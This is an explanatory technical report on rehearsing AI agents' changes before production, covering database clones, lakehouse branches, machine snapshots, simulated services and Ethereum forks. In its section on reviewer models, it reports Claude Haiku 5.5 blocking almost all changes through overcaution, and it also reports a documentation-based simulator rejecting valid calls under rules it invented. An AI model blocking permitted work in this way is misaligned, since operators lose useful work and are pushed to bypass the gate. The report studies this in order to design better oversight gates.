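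Another setting, `synchronous_standby_names`, lists the standbys that must confirm a transaction before the primary reports it as complete. If an agent enters a name that matches no standby, transactions that require this confirmation wait indefinitely. A dry run can test for this reliably only if the cloned standby has the same name as the real one. Otherwise, the correct production name would make transactions hang on the clone, and a name that exists only on the clone would pass the dry run but make them hang in production.

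A clone may also have fewer servers than production. PostgresAI illustrates its design with a two-server clone and a production cluster of one primary and two standbys. A setting that makes commits wait for confirmation from both standbys could work in production, but commits would hang on that clone. The operator would have to add a third server to the clone, or leave that setting out of the dry run and review it separately.

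### A table that is too small

Dropping a table usually takes milliseconds on a small test database. In one PGAIBench scenario, the production table holds 5.1 TiB, while the lab copy has 128 rows. Dropping the production table can stall the standby, which replays the log in order and can't apply later changes until it has removed the table's files.

`ADD CHECK` also holds its lock longer on larger tables. A server that reads one gigabyte per second needs about an hour and a half to read 5.1 TiB. A test on 128 rows shows that the command has the right syntax and that those rows obey the rule, but it gives almost no indication of how long customers would be locked out.

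Copy-on-write makes full-size forks practical, but commands can run faster or slower on them than on production. When an agent drops a table on a fork that shares its blocks with production, the storage system can't free those blocks because production still uses them, so the drop may finish faster than it would on the original. Reads can be slower, since a new fork starts with little of the data in memory. If a command is risky because of its disk work, the operator may need to test it on a full physical copy on similar hardware, with a full-size standby as well.

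The number of connections and repetitions can matter as much as size, as with the temporary-table function mentioned earlier. In 2023 and 2024, production servers at several PostgresAI customers went down because too many queries were competing for access to Postgres's lock manager, which tracks locks. The company then studied the problem in synthetic environments.

In a related test, the sixth execution of a query on a table split into many parts locked all 52 tables and indexes involved. The query was a prepared one, which an application can run repeatedly with different values. Postgres normally plans the first five executions for their specific values, then builds a general plan on the sixth. Without specific values, the planner couldn't rule out any part of the table, so it had to lock everything. A dry run that executed the query five times would have missed this. The gate therefore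 needs a test that repeats queries over the same connections, as a real application does.

These requirements raise the cost of a useful clone. In its price example, PostgresAI compares ten full copies at $8,478 a month with DBLab branches at $799. The branches all share one server, and the calculation leaves out the storage and computing power their changes need. This setup may be enough to check which rows a plan changes. A rehearsal with a standby, thousands of connections and reliable timings will cost more, especially if other branches on the same machine must not disturb it.

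### Reviewers who misread the evidence

Without measurements from the clone, a model reviewing a change may reject a safe one because the command looks dangerous. In PGAIBench, PostgresAI found that the measurements prevented such false alarms for most models, but two models made serious mistakes when given the measurements.

GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, approved a dangerous `SET NOT NULL` command after a quick test on a small table. The command forbids null values in a column, and Postgres usually has to hold an access exclusive lock while it checks every row for them. The measured time was correct for the test table, but GLM-5.3 applied it to a table where the lock would last much longer.

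The operator can make this mistake less likely by giving the reviewer the test conditions along with the result. "Passed in 8 milliseconds" is much less reassuring next to "128 rows on the clone, 2 billion in production". Some of this checking doesn't need a language model. A fixed rule could reject a lock time measured on a table far smaller than the real one, or require a plan that avoids reading the table under the lock.

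Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, made the opposite mistake by overreacting to noisy measurements from the clone and blocking almost everything. Such a reviewer would make the gate nearly useless, and people would probably look for a way around it.

A baseline would help here, as it did for the retailer's purchase orders. The operator can get one by running the same load on the clone several times without the change. Suppose the slowest 1% of queries take between 40 and 90 milliseconds in these runs. A result of 85 milliseconds after the change is then no reason to block it, while 900 milliseconds clearly is. Without the baseline, a reviewer could easily mistake normal variation, such as a rise from 50 to 85 milliseconds, for harm.

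The two errors also limit how far the replay's figures apply to another company. The Auditor is part of the process that blocked 12 of 13 harms, so replacing it with another model could change both the missed harms and the false alarms. An operator who switches models should run the same set of known safe and harmful changes through the gate again.

PostgresAI's design also sends measurements from production back to the Analyst and the Auditor after each change. An operator could compare these with the clone's measurements and find, for example, that lock times are usually shorter on the clone than in production. But this feedback covers only approved changes, so it doesn't show whether blocked changes would have been safe. To estimate false alarms, the operator would need to have experts re-examine a sample of the blocked changes, or test them on a more realistic clone.

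## Data lakehouses: publishing the fork itself

After a rehearsal on a Postgres clone, the same steps still have to run in production, which may have locks or table sizes that the clone lacked. In a data lakehouse, an operator can often skip the second run by publishing the tables the agent produced on the fork. A lakehouse stores analytical tables, such as sales histories and forecasts, as files in cloud storage, and a catalogue records which files make up each version of each table.

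Bauplan sells a lakehouse designed for agents. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the part that handles forks and versions. Three of the paper's six authors, including the project's lead, work for Bauplan, and the company's staff wrote or co-wrote all the other Bauplan papers discussed here. The usage figures come from the company's own logs.

### From a run to a merge

Bauplan keeps its tables in Apache Iceberg, an open format in which data files never change once written. Each write adds new files and a snapshot listing the files that now make up the table. GitLake then records a commit, which identifies the current snapshot of every table in the lakehouse. A branch is a pointer to a commit, so creating a branch copies no data. Production is the branch named main.

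An agent usually works by running a pipeline, a chain of programs that each turn existing tables into a new one. When the agent starts a pipeline on main, Bauplan opens a temporary branch. The programs read production data but write their results only to the branch, and Bauplan runs the operator's tests on those results. If everything succeeds, Bauplan merges the branch into main and deletes the branch. The merge is atomic, so readers see either all of its changes or none. It updates only the catalogue and moves no data, so it takes little work even for very large tables.

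Sheng and colleagues illustrate this with three tables named Parent, Child and Grandchild, each computed from the one before. For the retailer, these could be cleaned sales, weekly demand and reorder points. One run succeeds and publishes new versions of all three. The next run writes a new Parent and then crashes.

| What readers of main see | Parent | Child | Grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the successful run | version 1 | version 1 | version 1 |
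| After the failed run, if it wrote directly to main | version 2 | version 1 | version 1 |
| After the failed run, if it wrote to a temporary branch | version 1 | version 1 | version 1 |

If a run fails partway through writing directly to main, the three tables are each still valid, so Iceberg reports no error. A dashboard would show this week's sales next to reorder points computed from last week's. If the run writes to a temporary branch instead, readers still see the complete older tables. The failed branch stays open, so engineers can query the unfinished tables to find the fault.

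A dashboard could still mix versions if it sends one query just before a merge and another just after. Specifying the same commit in both queries avoids this.

### No second execution

After the merge, users read the same files that the tests read on the branch. Plan replay can't guarantee this. If a pipeline uses today's date, draws a random sample or installs a newer software package, its second run may give a different result, even on unchanged data.

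Publishing the fork suits a lakehouse because scheduled jobs usually write its tables, so a table may stay unchanged for hours. The overhead of creating and merging branches is small for a job that processes millions of rows. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* that the method may be less suited to very frequent, small updates.

Bauplan's documentation page *Conflict Management* recommends that only scheduled jobs write to main, after people have reviewed and merged the jobs' code. Following this advice loses part of the advantage of publishing the fork itself, because the reviewer approves the code but the tables that go live come from a later run. That run can have its own temporary branch and tests, but probably nobody looks at its tables before they go live.

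### When main has moved

Suppose an agent computes revenue from the price table at 2 a.m., another job corrects the prices at 3 a.m., and a reviewer merges the agent's branch at 9 a.m. The merge conflicts that Bauplan describes arise when two branches write the same table. The agent only read the prices, so the merge would probably succeed, leaving main with the corrected prices and revenue computed from the old ones. Bauplan records the commit from which each run started, so an operator could check before merging whether any input table has changed since that commit, and rerun the pipeline if one has.

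Bauplan catches only some conflicts. If two users branch off before a table exists and both create it, Bauplan accepts the first merge and rejects the second. The second user then has to run the pipeline again on a fresh branch. But if the second user branches off after the first merge and gives an unrelated table the same name, Bauplan treats it as an ordinary update and replaces the first user's table without an error. The old version can still be recovered if someone notices the replacement. Bauplan recommends giving each user a separate namespace, which works like a folder. This seems wise for agents too, since several could easily choose the same name, such as `sales_summary`.

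In *GitLake*, Sheng and colleagues report about ten merge conflicts per 100,000 attempts. They explain that code generates the tables, so a conflict arises only when two parties change that code at the same time. The outdated revenue and the overwritten table would not count as conflicts, because both merges succeed, so the rate of harmful merges could be higher than the conflict rate.

Other systems merge individual rows. In MatrixOne, the database that Gou and colleagues extended, a merge compares both branches with their common starting point and keeps both sets of changes where they affect different rows. If both branches changed the same row in different ways, the operator can let the merge fail or keep one side's version. In the lakehouse tools Nessie and lakeFS, two branches that change the same table conflict even if they change different rows.

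Merging by row rejects less work but creates more combinations that nobody has tested. Two agents could each order $60,000 of stock under a shared $100,000 limit. Each branch would pass its own check, but the merged table would exceed the limit. Dolt's documentation describes a similar problem, in which one branch adds a row that refers to a record in another table while the other branch deletes that record. Dolt accepts the merge, even though the new row refers to a record that no longer exists.

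An operator can catch such problems by merging the agent's work into a fresh branch from main and repeating the checks there before publishing it. If main changes again before then, the operator has to start over. Chronos, from Zhou and colleagues, automates part of this. Before publishing a merge, it confirms that neither branch has changed since it compared them, and repeats the comparison if one has. Its procedure doesn't include rerunning the application's own tests.

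### A failed run that another agent continues

Sheng and colleagues also searched for flaws in Bauplan's design using Alloy, a tool that checks a simplified model of a system for sequences of events that break a rule. Their model contains commits, branches and pipelines that write one table at a time, and they assume that Iceberg handles each individual table correctly.

Alloy found a sequence that still produces the mixture of old and new tables. A run fails after writing a new Parent table, and its branch stays open for debugging. Another agent creates a branch from that one, does some other work and merges the result into main. The merge is atomic, as intended, but it publishes the new Parent with the old Child and Grandchild.

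Bauplan could prevent this by hiding failed branches, much as Postgres hides the changes of failed transactions. But then, if only the program that computes Child was faulty, an agent that fixed it would have to compute Parent again instead of continuing from the finished one. Sheng and colleagues hadn't settled on a solution by July 2026. One compromise might be to let agents build on a failed branch but block any merge until they have completed all the tables of the original run. There may be other flaws, because the model is preliminary and Alloy searches only a limited range of cases.

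### What a verifier can check

An atomic merge can still publish a wrong table, so the operator needs a good way to decide which branches to merge. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes a prototype in which a verifier makes this decision. The verifier is a program that takes a branch and returns yes or no, like an acceptance test for its tables. The data's owner writes it, and it runs outside the agent's control.

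In the demonstration, a pipeline that processes New York taxi data crashes because of a mismatch between the NumPy and pandas packages. An agent reads the logs, queries the tables and tries repairs on branches. The verifier then determines whether the agent's branch can be merged into main.

Tagliabue and Greco present the prototype as a feasibility demonstration and give no success rates, but they report that success varied greatly between models. GPT-5-mini failed to repair the pipeline, though it didn't disrupt the lakehouse. The fault was also fairly easy to check for, because a pipeline with the wrong packages crashes. A repair that runs but produces plausible, wrong totals would be a much harder test of the verifier.

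An operator can also remove the agent's permission to merge into main, so that a person has to approve the result. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2026) describes this arrangement for the same kind of repair. The verifier makes a first check, and then an engineer reviews and merges the branch.

Some checks are simple. For example, a Bauplan program can declare which columns it will produce, and if it returns an extra one, the run fails before storing anything. Checking whether the values are right is harder. In *Skill Issues*, Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues (2026) generated 780 tasks for lakehouse agents, each with its own automatic checks. In one task, the agent has to build a table of ridership between pairs of subway stations. Before merging, it has to confirm that the table is readable and not empty, that it contains no trips from a station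 to itself, and that total ridership is positive.

A table that left out half the trips would pass all of these checks. The benchmark's own verifier would catch the error, because it recomputes the whole table from the source data and compares the result with the agent's version. It can do this because somebody has already written the correct query. An operator who had that query wouldn't need an agent to build the table, so a verifier in production will often have to rely on partial tests, such as comparing total ridership with a figure from the ticketing system.

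### Too many branches to review

Tagliabue (2026), in *Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once*, reports that Bauplan's users and agents created over a million branches in one quarter. *GitLake* reports hundreds of thousands per week, with 95% created in about 80 milliseconds or less. But it also puts the total number of branches used so far at hundreds of thousands, which doesn't fit the other two counts, so all three are best treated as rough. Bauplan opens a temporary branch for every pipeline run, and most of these probably never need a human reviewer.

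Even so, Sheng and colleagues expect review to become the bottleneck soon, because agents can produce analyses faster than people can check them. Tagliabue proposes leaving competing branches unmerged and querying them together. In his example, three agents forecast an online shop's sales for the next day. All three forecasts include some sales, so the system can report that as settled. They differ on whether more than 2% of visitors will buy something, so the answer to that question is "mixed".

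This could spare people reviewing forecasts that nobody needs to publish. But the versions may agree only because all three agents used the same faulty data.

### Which systems can publish a fork

According to Gou and colleagues, Neon, Snowflake and Supabase let users create writable forks but can't merge them back, so if production has changed since the fork, the operator has to replay the plan. Bauplan, Nessie, lakeFS, Dolt and MatrixOne can all merge. MatrixOne can merge only when both sides have compatible columns, so a plan that adds a column, such as the one for loyalty tiers, would probably still need a replay.

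A plan may also change more than one system, such as a product database and the search index built from it. If the two merge separately, customers might briefly find products in search that the database doesn't list yet. Chronos avoids this by first writing the new versions to every system without making them visible. Once every system confirms it has stored its part, a single update makes all the changes visible together. If a system fails before then, readers keep seeing the old state everywhere. Zhou and colleagues have implemented this for three relational databases, a vector database and their own file system, but not yet for data lakes.

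None of these systems can put a payment or a shipment on a branch and merge it later. Bauplan prevents external effects during a run by cutting the pipeline's programs off from the internet. They begin later, when another program acts on the published tables. If the retailer merges a table of purchase orders and its ordering program sends the orders to suppliers an hour later, an engineer can restore the earlier table, but the suppliers may already have shipped the goods.

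## Forking a whole machine, and the services that cannot be forked

Bauplan's pipelines read and write tables, so forking the tables covers everything they change. Many agents instead work on an ordinary computer, where they edit files, install packages, keep programs running and connect to databases. As Ang and colleagues' Python example showed, forking only the program lets its writes leak into the real database, while forking only the database leaves the program with stale cached data.

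A leak harms production directly, whereas stale data can do harm later by letting a faulty plan pass the dry run. Suppose the retailer's purchasing program loaded the old reorder points into memory before the dry run. On the fork, the agent changes 1,800 of them in the database, but the program keeps using the values in memory and writes the usual 200 orders, so the faulty new rule would look harmless.

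To avoid this, the fork has to capture everything the running session depends on, such as open files, cached table details and shell variables, at the same moment.

### Saving the whole session

Existing tools do only part of what forking a whole machine requires. A container, which packages a program with its files and isolates it from the rest of the machine, normally restarts from its original image and loses whatever was in memory. CRIU, a Linux tool, can save running processes to disk and restart them later, but Ang and colleagues call it fragile for interactive sessions. Virtual machines preserve more but take too much time and storage for frequent forking.

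The Columbia group's own system, Checkpoint-lite, uses a component's built-in forking where it exists, as in some databases and file systems. It saves everything else at the operating-system level and shares unchanged data by copy-on-write.

In preliminary results, Checkpoint-lite saved a file system in 66 milliseconds regardless of its size, while a container-based method took 11.21 seconds for 2 GB. For 1 GB of memory and files together, Checkpoint-lite took 1.46 seconds, against 8.84 seconds for the container tool Podman with CRIU. The tests did not check whether the restored parts were consistent with each other. Ang and colleagues list consistent snapshots across databases, files and programs as an open research problem, because no single transaction covers all three.

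### A frozen original and a single winner

*Fork, Explore, Commit*, whose design makes the original read-only while it has branches, has so far produced a working file system called BranchFS. When a program first changes a file on a branch, BranchFS copies the whole file into that branch's folder. To read a file, it searches that folder, then those of any parent branches, and finally the original. Deleting a file leaves a marker, so the original version doesn't reappear.

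When a branch commits, BranchFS applies its deletions and changed files to the parent and increments a counter there, which invalidates all the other branches made from the same parent. Because of this first-commit-wins rule, BranchFS never has to merge two sets of changes, but an agent can't combine the good parts of two attempts. The rule also favours speed, so if three branches try to repair the same fault and the tests are weak, a quick, poor repair can be committed before a careful one is finished. The accompanying Python library therefore has a mode that runs several candidates and commits the one with the highest score.

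A dry run needs only one branch. *Fork, Explore, Commit* suggests using one to try a package upgrade and discarding it if something breaks.

On a machine with six processor cores and 8 GB of memory, BranchFS created a branch in about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the original held 100 files or 10,000. A commit took 0.3 milliseconds for 1 KB of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB. BranchFS read files at 1,655 MB per second, compared with 8,800 on the normal file system. A mode that bypasses BranchFS for unchanged files reached 7,236. Writing was slightly faster than normal because BranchFS ignores requests to wait until data is on the disk, so a job that writes a lot could finish sooner in the dry run than in production.

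BranchFS doesn't fork memory, so the purchasing program's stale data would remain a problem. The design relies on a new Linux system call to fork memory, but that call was only a proposal when the paper came out. An agent could also change production by writing through a link on the branch that points to an absolute path outside it, because the link still leads to the real file. An operator should look for such links beforehand or hide everything outside the branch from the agent.

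A newer sandbox, *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), intercepts every file operation before it reaches the operating system, so it can fork files without a special file system driver.

### One snapshot for local and remote state

An agent may also change data on a server that the operator can't freeze or copy. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cleans records in a remote database and writes a local report about it. If the operator restores only the local files, the report no longer matches the database.

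Planarian runs the agent's local tools inside a container and sends its remote requests through a proxy that logs each one. Before a snapshot, it waits for running commands and requests to finish, blocks new ones and freezes the container. It then saves the processes with CRIU, takes a copy-on-write snapshot of the files and records the current position in the request log. Because nothing can change in the meantime, all three capture the same moment.

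The log position doesn't contain a copy of the remote data, so to return to a snapshot, Planarian undoes the later remote requests in reverse order and then restores the container. For a database, the proxy wraps each command in a transaction that saves the old values of the rows before the command runs and records which rows it affected afterwards. The proxy can then restore changed or deleted rows and remove new ones. If it can't prepare an undo for a request, it rejects the request before it runs. The prototype supports only SQL, the language of relational databases.

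Undoing changes this way repairs production after the agent has acted, so it is not a dry run. The agent's commands run on the real database, where customers may see the results before Planarian reverses them. Planarian also relies on nobody else changing the same data. Suppose the stock table lists 50 bottles, the agent wrongly raises this to 80, and a customer buys one, leaving 79. Restoring the saved row gives 50, although the shop now has only 49.

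A real dry run requires the remote service to support forking too, as Neon and Dolt do. Planarian has hooks for connecting to such services. If a service can only undo changes, Planarian stops the forked container from using it, because the fork and the original would otherwise write to the same data.

The agent's record of its own work can become outdated too. After a rollback, the conversation still lists commands whose effects no longer exist. Planarian keeps this history so that the agent can learn from failed attempts, but adds a description of the restored state. Operators should likewise describe the state of production to the agent before a re-run. Otherwise, an agent that continues the same conversation on production may assume that a column it added on the fork is already there.

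Guo and colleagues measured how much time snapshots add by replaying recorded agent runs on a 24-core server with 128 GB of memory. With a snapshot after every tool call, Planarian added 1% to the total time of nine system administration tasks, while full container snapshots added 20%. On 16 software build and configuration tasks, Planarian added less than 3% and full container snapshots added 59%. On 50 tasks that changed a Postgres database through the proxy, Planarian added 3%. Most of the snapshot work happens while the agent is waiting for its language model, so snapshots would add more time with a faster model.

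| | Checkpoint-lite | BranchFS | Planarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Forks them | Forks them | Forks them |
| Memory and running programs | Forks them | Proposed only | Forks them |
| Databases | Uses the database's own forks where available | Not covered | Undoes SQL changes, or connects to the database's own forks |
| Discarding a failed attempt | Returns to a checkpoint | Deletes the branch's changes | Undoes remote changes and restores the container |
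| Publishing a successful one | No merge procedure described | Applies the first successful branch to the frozen original | Remote changes are already live; a local fork has no merge step |

### Holding back external effects

None of the three systems can fork an email provider or a bank. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, points out that external effects often can't be undone because they are in systems the agent doesn't own. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offer any form of rollback.

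Sometimes the system can hold the effect back until the run has succeeded. *Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which it can roll back, from messages and network requests, which it has to delay, audit or compensate for. *Atomix* (2026) tested such a delay with a working mail connection and five kinds of interruption, including a failed tool and a veto just before the commit. No email went out in any of the 500 runs where it should have been held back. Two older methods did equally well, but needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

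The reviewer can also inspect held messages. For example, the retailer's 260 purchase orders could wait in an outbox on the fork, where the operator could read exactly what each supplier would receive.

Holding an effect works only if the plan can continue without an answer. Suppose the agent must store a supplier's confirmation number before scheduling the delivery. The supplier sends the number only after receiving the order, but the dry run holds the order until the plan has finished. The dry run therefore needs a substitute for the supplier that can provide a number.

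### Four substitutes and the errors they hide

There are four common substitutes for an outside service. Suppose a plan charges a customer $80 and then marks the order as paid.

| Substitute | What the agent receives | An error it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Stub | A prepared message that the payment succeeded | The bank declines the card |
| Recorded response | The real answer to an earlier, similar payment | The card has expired since then |
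| Provider's test mode | An answer from the provider's own software, without a real payment | The real customer has a spending limit that the test customer lacks |
| Language model imitating the service | A newly written, plausible answer | The provider has an undocumented rule that forbids the payment |

Macha's *Agent Simulations*, documentation for a customer service product, describes a dry run with stubs. The agent works through past support tickets and reads live data, but when it tries to reply to a customer or change a ticket, it receives a prepared success message. Macha warns that the live data may be newer than the ticket, so the agent might see a refund the customer received after complaining.

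Mixing live reads with stubbed writes can also bring back inconsistent state. If the agent marks a ticket as solved and then checks it, the real ticket will still be open. The operator can avoid this by saving the agent's writes on the fork and having the agent read from there before it reads from the live service.

Stubs that always succeed also leave out the failures a plan has to handle. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) lists timeouts, partial failures and rate limits among the differences between simulated and real calls. A failure can be particularly expensive when a payment goes through but its confirmation gets lost, because the agent sees a timeout, tries again and charges the customer twice. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) compared agents under clean conditions with agents facing problems such as unreliable tools. The gap was large and uneven, and a bigger model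 didn't reliably close it.

Since forking takes few resources, the operator can run the same plan against several stubs. One could accept the payment, another decline it, and a third accept it but never confirm. A plan that uses three outside services, with three stubs for each, would need 27 runs to cover every combination, which is practical for a short plan.

Recorded responses are more realistic than prepared ones, but they go out of date. *Firefly* (2026) stores real calls and their responses. If a language model finds a stored call with the same meaning as the agent's, the agent gets the recorded response. Otherwise, the model writes a response based on similar records or rejects the call. In tests, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agents were exact copies of real ones.

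This percentage measures where the answers came from, not whether the service would still give them. If a supplier replied last week that an item was in stock, the recording may be an exact copy and still be wrong today. Recordings also help less with a new plan, because it may make calls that nobody has recorded.

Many payment companies have a test mode that processes requests without moving money. The provider's own software checks each request, so the test mode can catch a wrongly formatted one that a stub would accept. But the test account usually has its own customers and cards, so a customer number from the fork may not exist there. The operator has to create matching test customers, who won't have the real customers' payment history. Measurements of how often test modes agree with live services are hard to find.

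### How closely a language model can imitate a service

A language model can imitate a service that cannot be forked, answering even calls that nobody has recorded or prepared for. The idea comes from ToolEmu (2023), which used a model to imitate tools in order to look for risky behaviour in agents. How useful this is in a dry run depends on whether the model accepts and rejects the same calls as the real service.

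Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MCP-Persona* with 50 recorded calls to Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar service. Half the calls had succeeded and half had failed. They recreated the state before each call so that a missing user or calendar couldn't explain a different result.

A simulator based only on Lark's documentation matched the real outcome in 58% of the calls, barely better than chance. It rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, which Wang and colleagues attribute to rules the model had invented, and accepted 8 of the 25 invalid ones. They also gave a language model examples of real calls and answers and had it write a simulator in Python. This program matched the real outcome in 94% of the calls, with two wrong rejections and one wrong acceptance.

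In a dry run, a wrong rejection can cause a false alarm, and a wrong acceptance can let a faulty plan pass. Even the better simulator could raise many false alarms in a long plan. If it rejects 8% of valid calls, and these errors are independent, a plan with 20 valid calls has only about a 19% chance of finishing without a false alarm. The sample is small, so the true rate could be quite different. The test also counted only success or failure, so it would miss a simulator that correctly accepts an order but returns the wrong price.

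Other studies measured how closely the imitated answers resemble real ones. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, trained a model on about 95,000 requests and answers from more than 7,000 services. They scored each of the model's answers from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shared with the real answer. On successful calls, the model scored 74 to 86 for services in its training data and 36 for new ones. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 13 on the new services.

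These scores are weak evidence for a dry run, because "payment accepted" and "payment declined" differ by only one word. The training data also excluded most failed calls, including those caused by temporary outages, so the model had few examples from which to learn how services fail.

High accuracy in simpler environments doesn't carry over well to real-world tools. In *From Word to World* (2025), trained models predicted the next state of two text-based worlds with 98% and 99% accuracy. On a benchmark of real-world tools, their F1 score, which penalises both omissions and errors, was only 49%.

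Judging whether a whole task succeeded may require less detail. *Gecko* (2026) used a language model to judge agent runs that used real tools and runs that used imitated ones. The judge recognised 96.7% of the successes with real tools and 91.3% with imitated ones. It caught 87.5% of the failures in both cases.

Imitated tools don't always need to give exact answers. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses them to train agents, where it matters little whether a simulated weather service gives the right temperature for Seattle, as long as the agent learns to ask for it correctly and use the answer.

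*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses imitated tools to estimate how often a new model will misbehave in internal use. To test these tools, the researchers showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same run and asked it to pick the real one. The two were hard to tell apart. Such realism can be enough to estimate a rate over many runs, where some errors may cancel out. But a dry run has to predict the outcome of one particular plan, and a realistic but wrong delivery date could let a bad plan pass.

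People are even harder to imitate. A language model can play a customer who receives an email about a price increase, and this may reveal that the agent handles complaints badly. But it can't reliably predict how many customers will cancel, because the fork doesn't contain their decisions. Nor could it have reliably predicted that the retailer's supplier would slow down, which happened only after the new orders arrived.

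## Blockchains: exact copies that go out of date

The retailer's dry run needed stubs because the operator couldn't copy the suppliers' systems. On Ethereum, a public blockchain where people trade digital currencies and run shared programs, the operator can copy the other parties' systems. Every full node, a computer that takes part in the network, keeps the same accounts, programs and stored data, and gets the same results when it runs the same instructions in the same order. A fork of Ethereum therefore includes the real code and balances of the exchanges and lending services a plan will use.

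When a dry run on such a fork differs from the real execution, it is usually because other people have changed the state in the meantime. Ethereum is therefore a good place to measure state drift separately from errors caused by an incomplete copy.

### How a transaction runs on a fork

People change Ethereum's state by sending transactions, which are signed instructions that transfer money or call a smart contract. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain with its own balance and numbered storage slots. One contract can call others, so a single transaction may run code in many of them. If the transaction fails, Ethereum undoes all its changes but still charges a fee.

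The network groups transactions into blocks and adds a new block about every 12 seconds. Within a block, each transaction starts from the state the previous one left. Every operation uses gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, and the sender limits how much gas the transaction may use. A transaction fails if it reaches that limit before it finishes.

To simulate a transaction, the operator chooses a block, and a node runs the transaction locally on the state at the end of that block, without sending anything to the network. The node reports whether the transaction succeeded, how much gas it used, which contracts it called and which storage slots it changed. Testing software can also move the fork's clock forward and act as any account without its private key, which is useful when a plan depends on other people's approval.

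Unlike a lakehouse, Ethereum can't merge a fork into the real chain, so the operator always has to send the transaction to the real chain after the dry run. This is plan replay. The instruction is the same both times, but the real transaction runs on a later state.

### Four minutes of drift

Heimbach and Babel (2026), in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, measured how much this delay matters. They took real transactions from September 2025, sampling 3,000 blocks a day on Ethereum and on Base, a cheaper network that runs the same kind of contracts and adds a block about every two seconds. They knew the exact state each transaction had originally run on, and reran it on the state at the end of the previous block and on states 5, 10 and 20 blocks earlier than that. The older states represent what a user or an agent would have seen while preparing the transaction.

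To measure success and cost, they simulated each transaction on older and older state, going back one block at a time until the simulation failed or they reached 20 blocks. On Ethereum, at least a tenth of the transactions had failed by 4 blocks back, and at least a quarter by 16 blocks, or a little over three minutes. At least half still worked at 20 blocks. On Base, at least three quarters still worked at 20 blocks, but that is only 40 seconds there. Some of these failures are weak evidence about the plan, because the simulations kept each transaction's original fee offer and a node could reject it just because fees had been higher a few minutes earlier.

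The estimated gas changed across these states for 13.9% of transactions on Ethereum and 46.0% on Base. On Ethereum the changes were mostly small, with a standard deviation averaging 0.57% of the mean estimate. An operator can usually handle them by setting the gas limit somewhat above the estimate, since an overestimate is largely harmless there. On Base the standard deviation averaged 6.88% of the mean, and for the most variable 1% of transactions it exceeded the mean, so a modest margin would not cover those transactions.

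The storage figures show how the transactions' effects changed. In the table, "read" is the number of slots that both runs read, as a share of the slots that either run read, and "written" is the same measure for writes. "Same value" is the share of slots written by both runs in which they stored the same value. All figures are averages over transactions.

| State used for the simulation | Ethereum: read | Written | Same value | Base: read | Written | Same value |
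|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the previous block | 97.1% | 94.6% | 78.5% | 93.5% | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| 5 blocks older | 92.2% | 83.5% | 65.3% | 87.9% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| 10 blocks older | 90.8% | 79.7% | 62.4% | 86.4% | 63.0% | 46.7% |
| 20 blocks older | 89.3% | 75.6% | 59.6% | 84.9% | 59.3% | 43.1% |

More than half of the difference in values at 20 blocks already appears in the top row, where the simulation misses only the earlier transactions in the same block. A faster reviewer can therefore remove only part of the drift. Even an agent that simulates on the newest block and sends its transaction immediately doesn't know which transactions will run just before its own.

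A real transaction can store a different value than its simulation did and still do exactly what the reviewer approved. Suppose an agent pays 5 tokens into an account that holds 100. The simulation stores 105, but someone else pays in 20 tokens first, so the real transaction stores 125. A gate should therefore check how much each account gained or lost, not the final balances. It is more serious if the real transaction writes to different slots, because that usually means the contract took a different path through its code.

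How quickly a result goes out of date depends on what the transaction does. When Ethereum transactions were also run on a state five blocks older, those that called token contracts still stored the same value in 73.3% of the slots written in both runs. For decentralised finance transactions, which include trading and lending through contracts, the share was 51.8%. An agent that pays invoices can therefore wait longer for approval than one that trades.

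Whether a transaction succeeds in a dry run can be a very poor guide to what it will do on the real chain. Much of the traffic on Base comes from trading programs that check for a price difference when their transaction runs and do nothing if they don't find one. Almost all of these transactions still succeeded on a state 20 blocks older. But even on the newest available state, the storage slots they wrote overlapped by only 45.3% with those they wrote on the real chain. A gate that checked only for errors would approve nearly all of them, whether or not they would trade.

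### When the order is known

If state drift causes most of these differences, they should nearly disappear when the fork has exactly the right state. Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*. To find out whether adding a safety rule to a contract would have changed any of its past transactions, they first had to show that their replays matched history.

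For each transaction, they forked Ethereum at the end of the previous block, ran the earlier transactions from the same block in their original order, and then ran the transaction itself. They compared whether it succeeded, its calls to other contracts and the values it stored with the real record, allowing small differences in the values.

Of 108,637 replays, 296 (0.27%) failed to match. In 173 of these, the transaction had run out of gas on the real chain but succeeded in the replay, because the researchers had given it a higher gas limit to leave room for the new rule. In another 12, a call from one contract to another ran out of gas in only one of the two runs, but the transaction ended the same way in both. The other 111 started from a slightly wrong state because an earlier transaction in the block had come out differently in the replay.

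Two contracts supplied about 93% of the replays, and one of them accounted for 106 of the 111 drift cases, so the rate could be quite different for other contracts. Still, the result suggests that an Ethereum fork is very accurate when the operator knows which transactions ran before the one being tested. The operator can know this for past transactions but not for a new plan. The gas failures are easier to avoid, because the operator can give the dry run the same gas limit as the real transaction. A higher limit could let a plan pass that will fail in production.

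### Forking a single exchange in memory

An agent that wants to test a trading position under many possible prices can copy a single exchange contract into memory instead of forking all of Ethereum. *State Twins* (Moore, 2026) describes this method, which is implemented in DeFiPy, a software toolkit Moore also wrote. The agent reads the contract's state from the chain once, makes as many copies as it needs and changes the price in each. In Moore's demonstration, 50 scenarios took less than a second after that first read.

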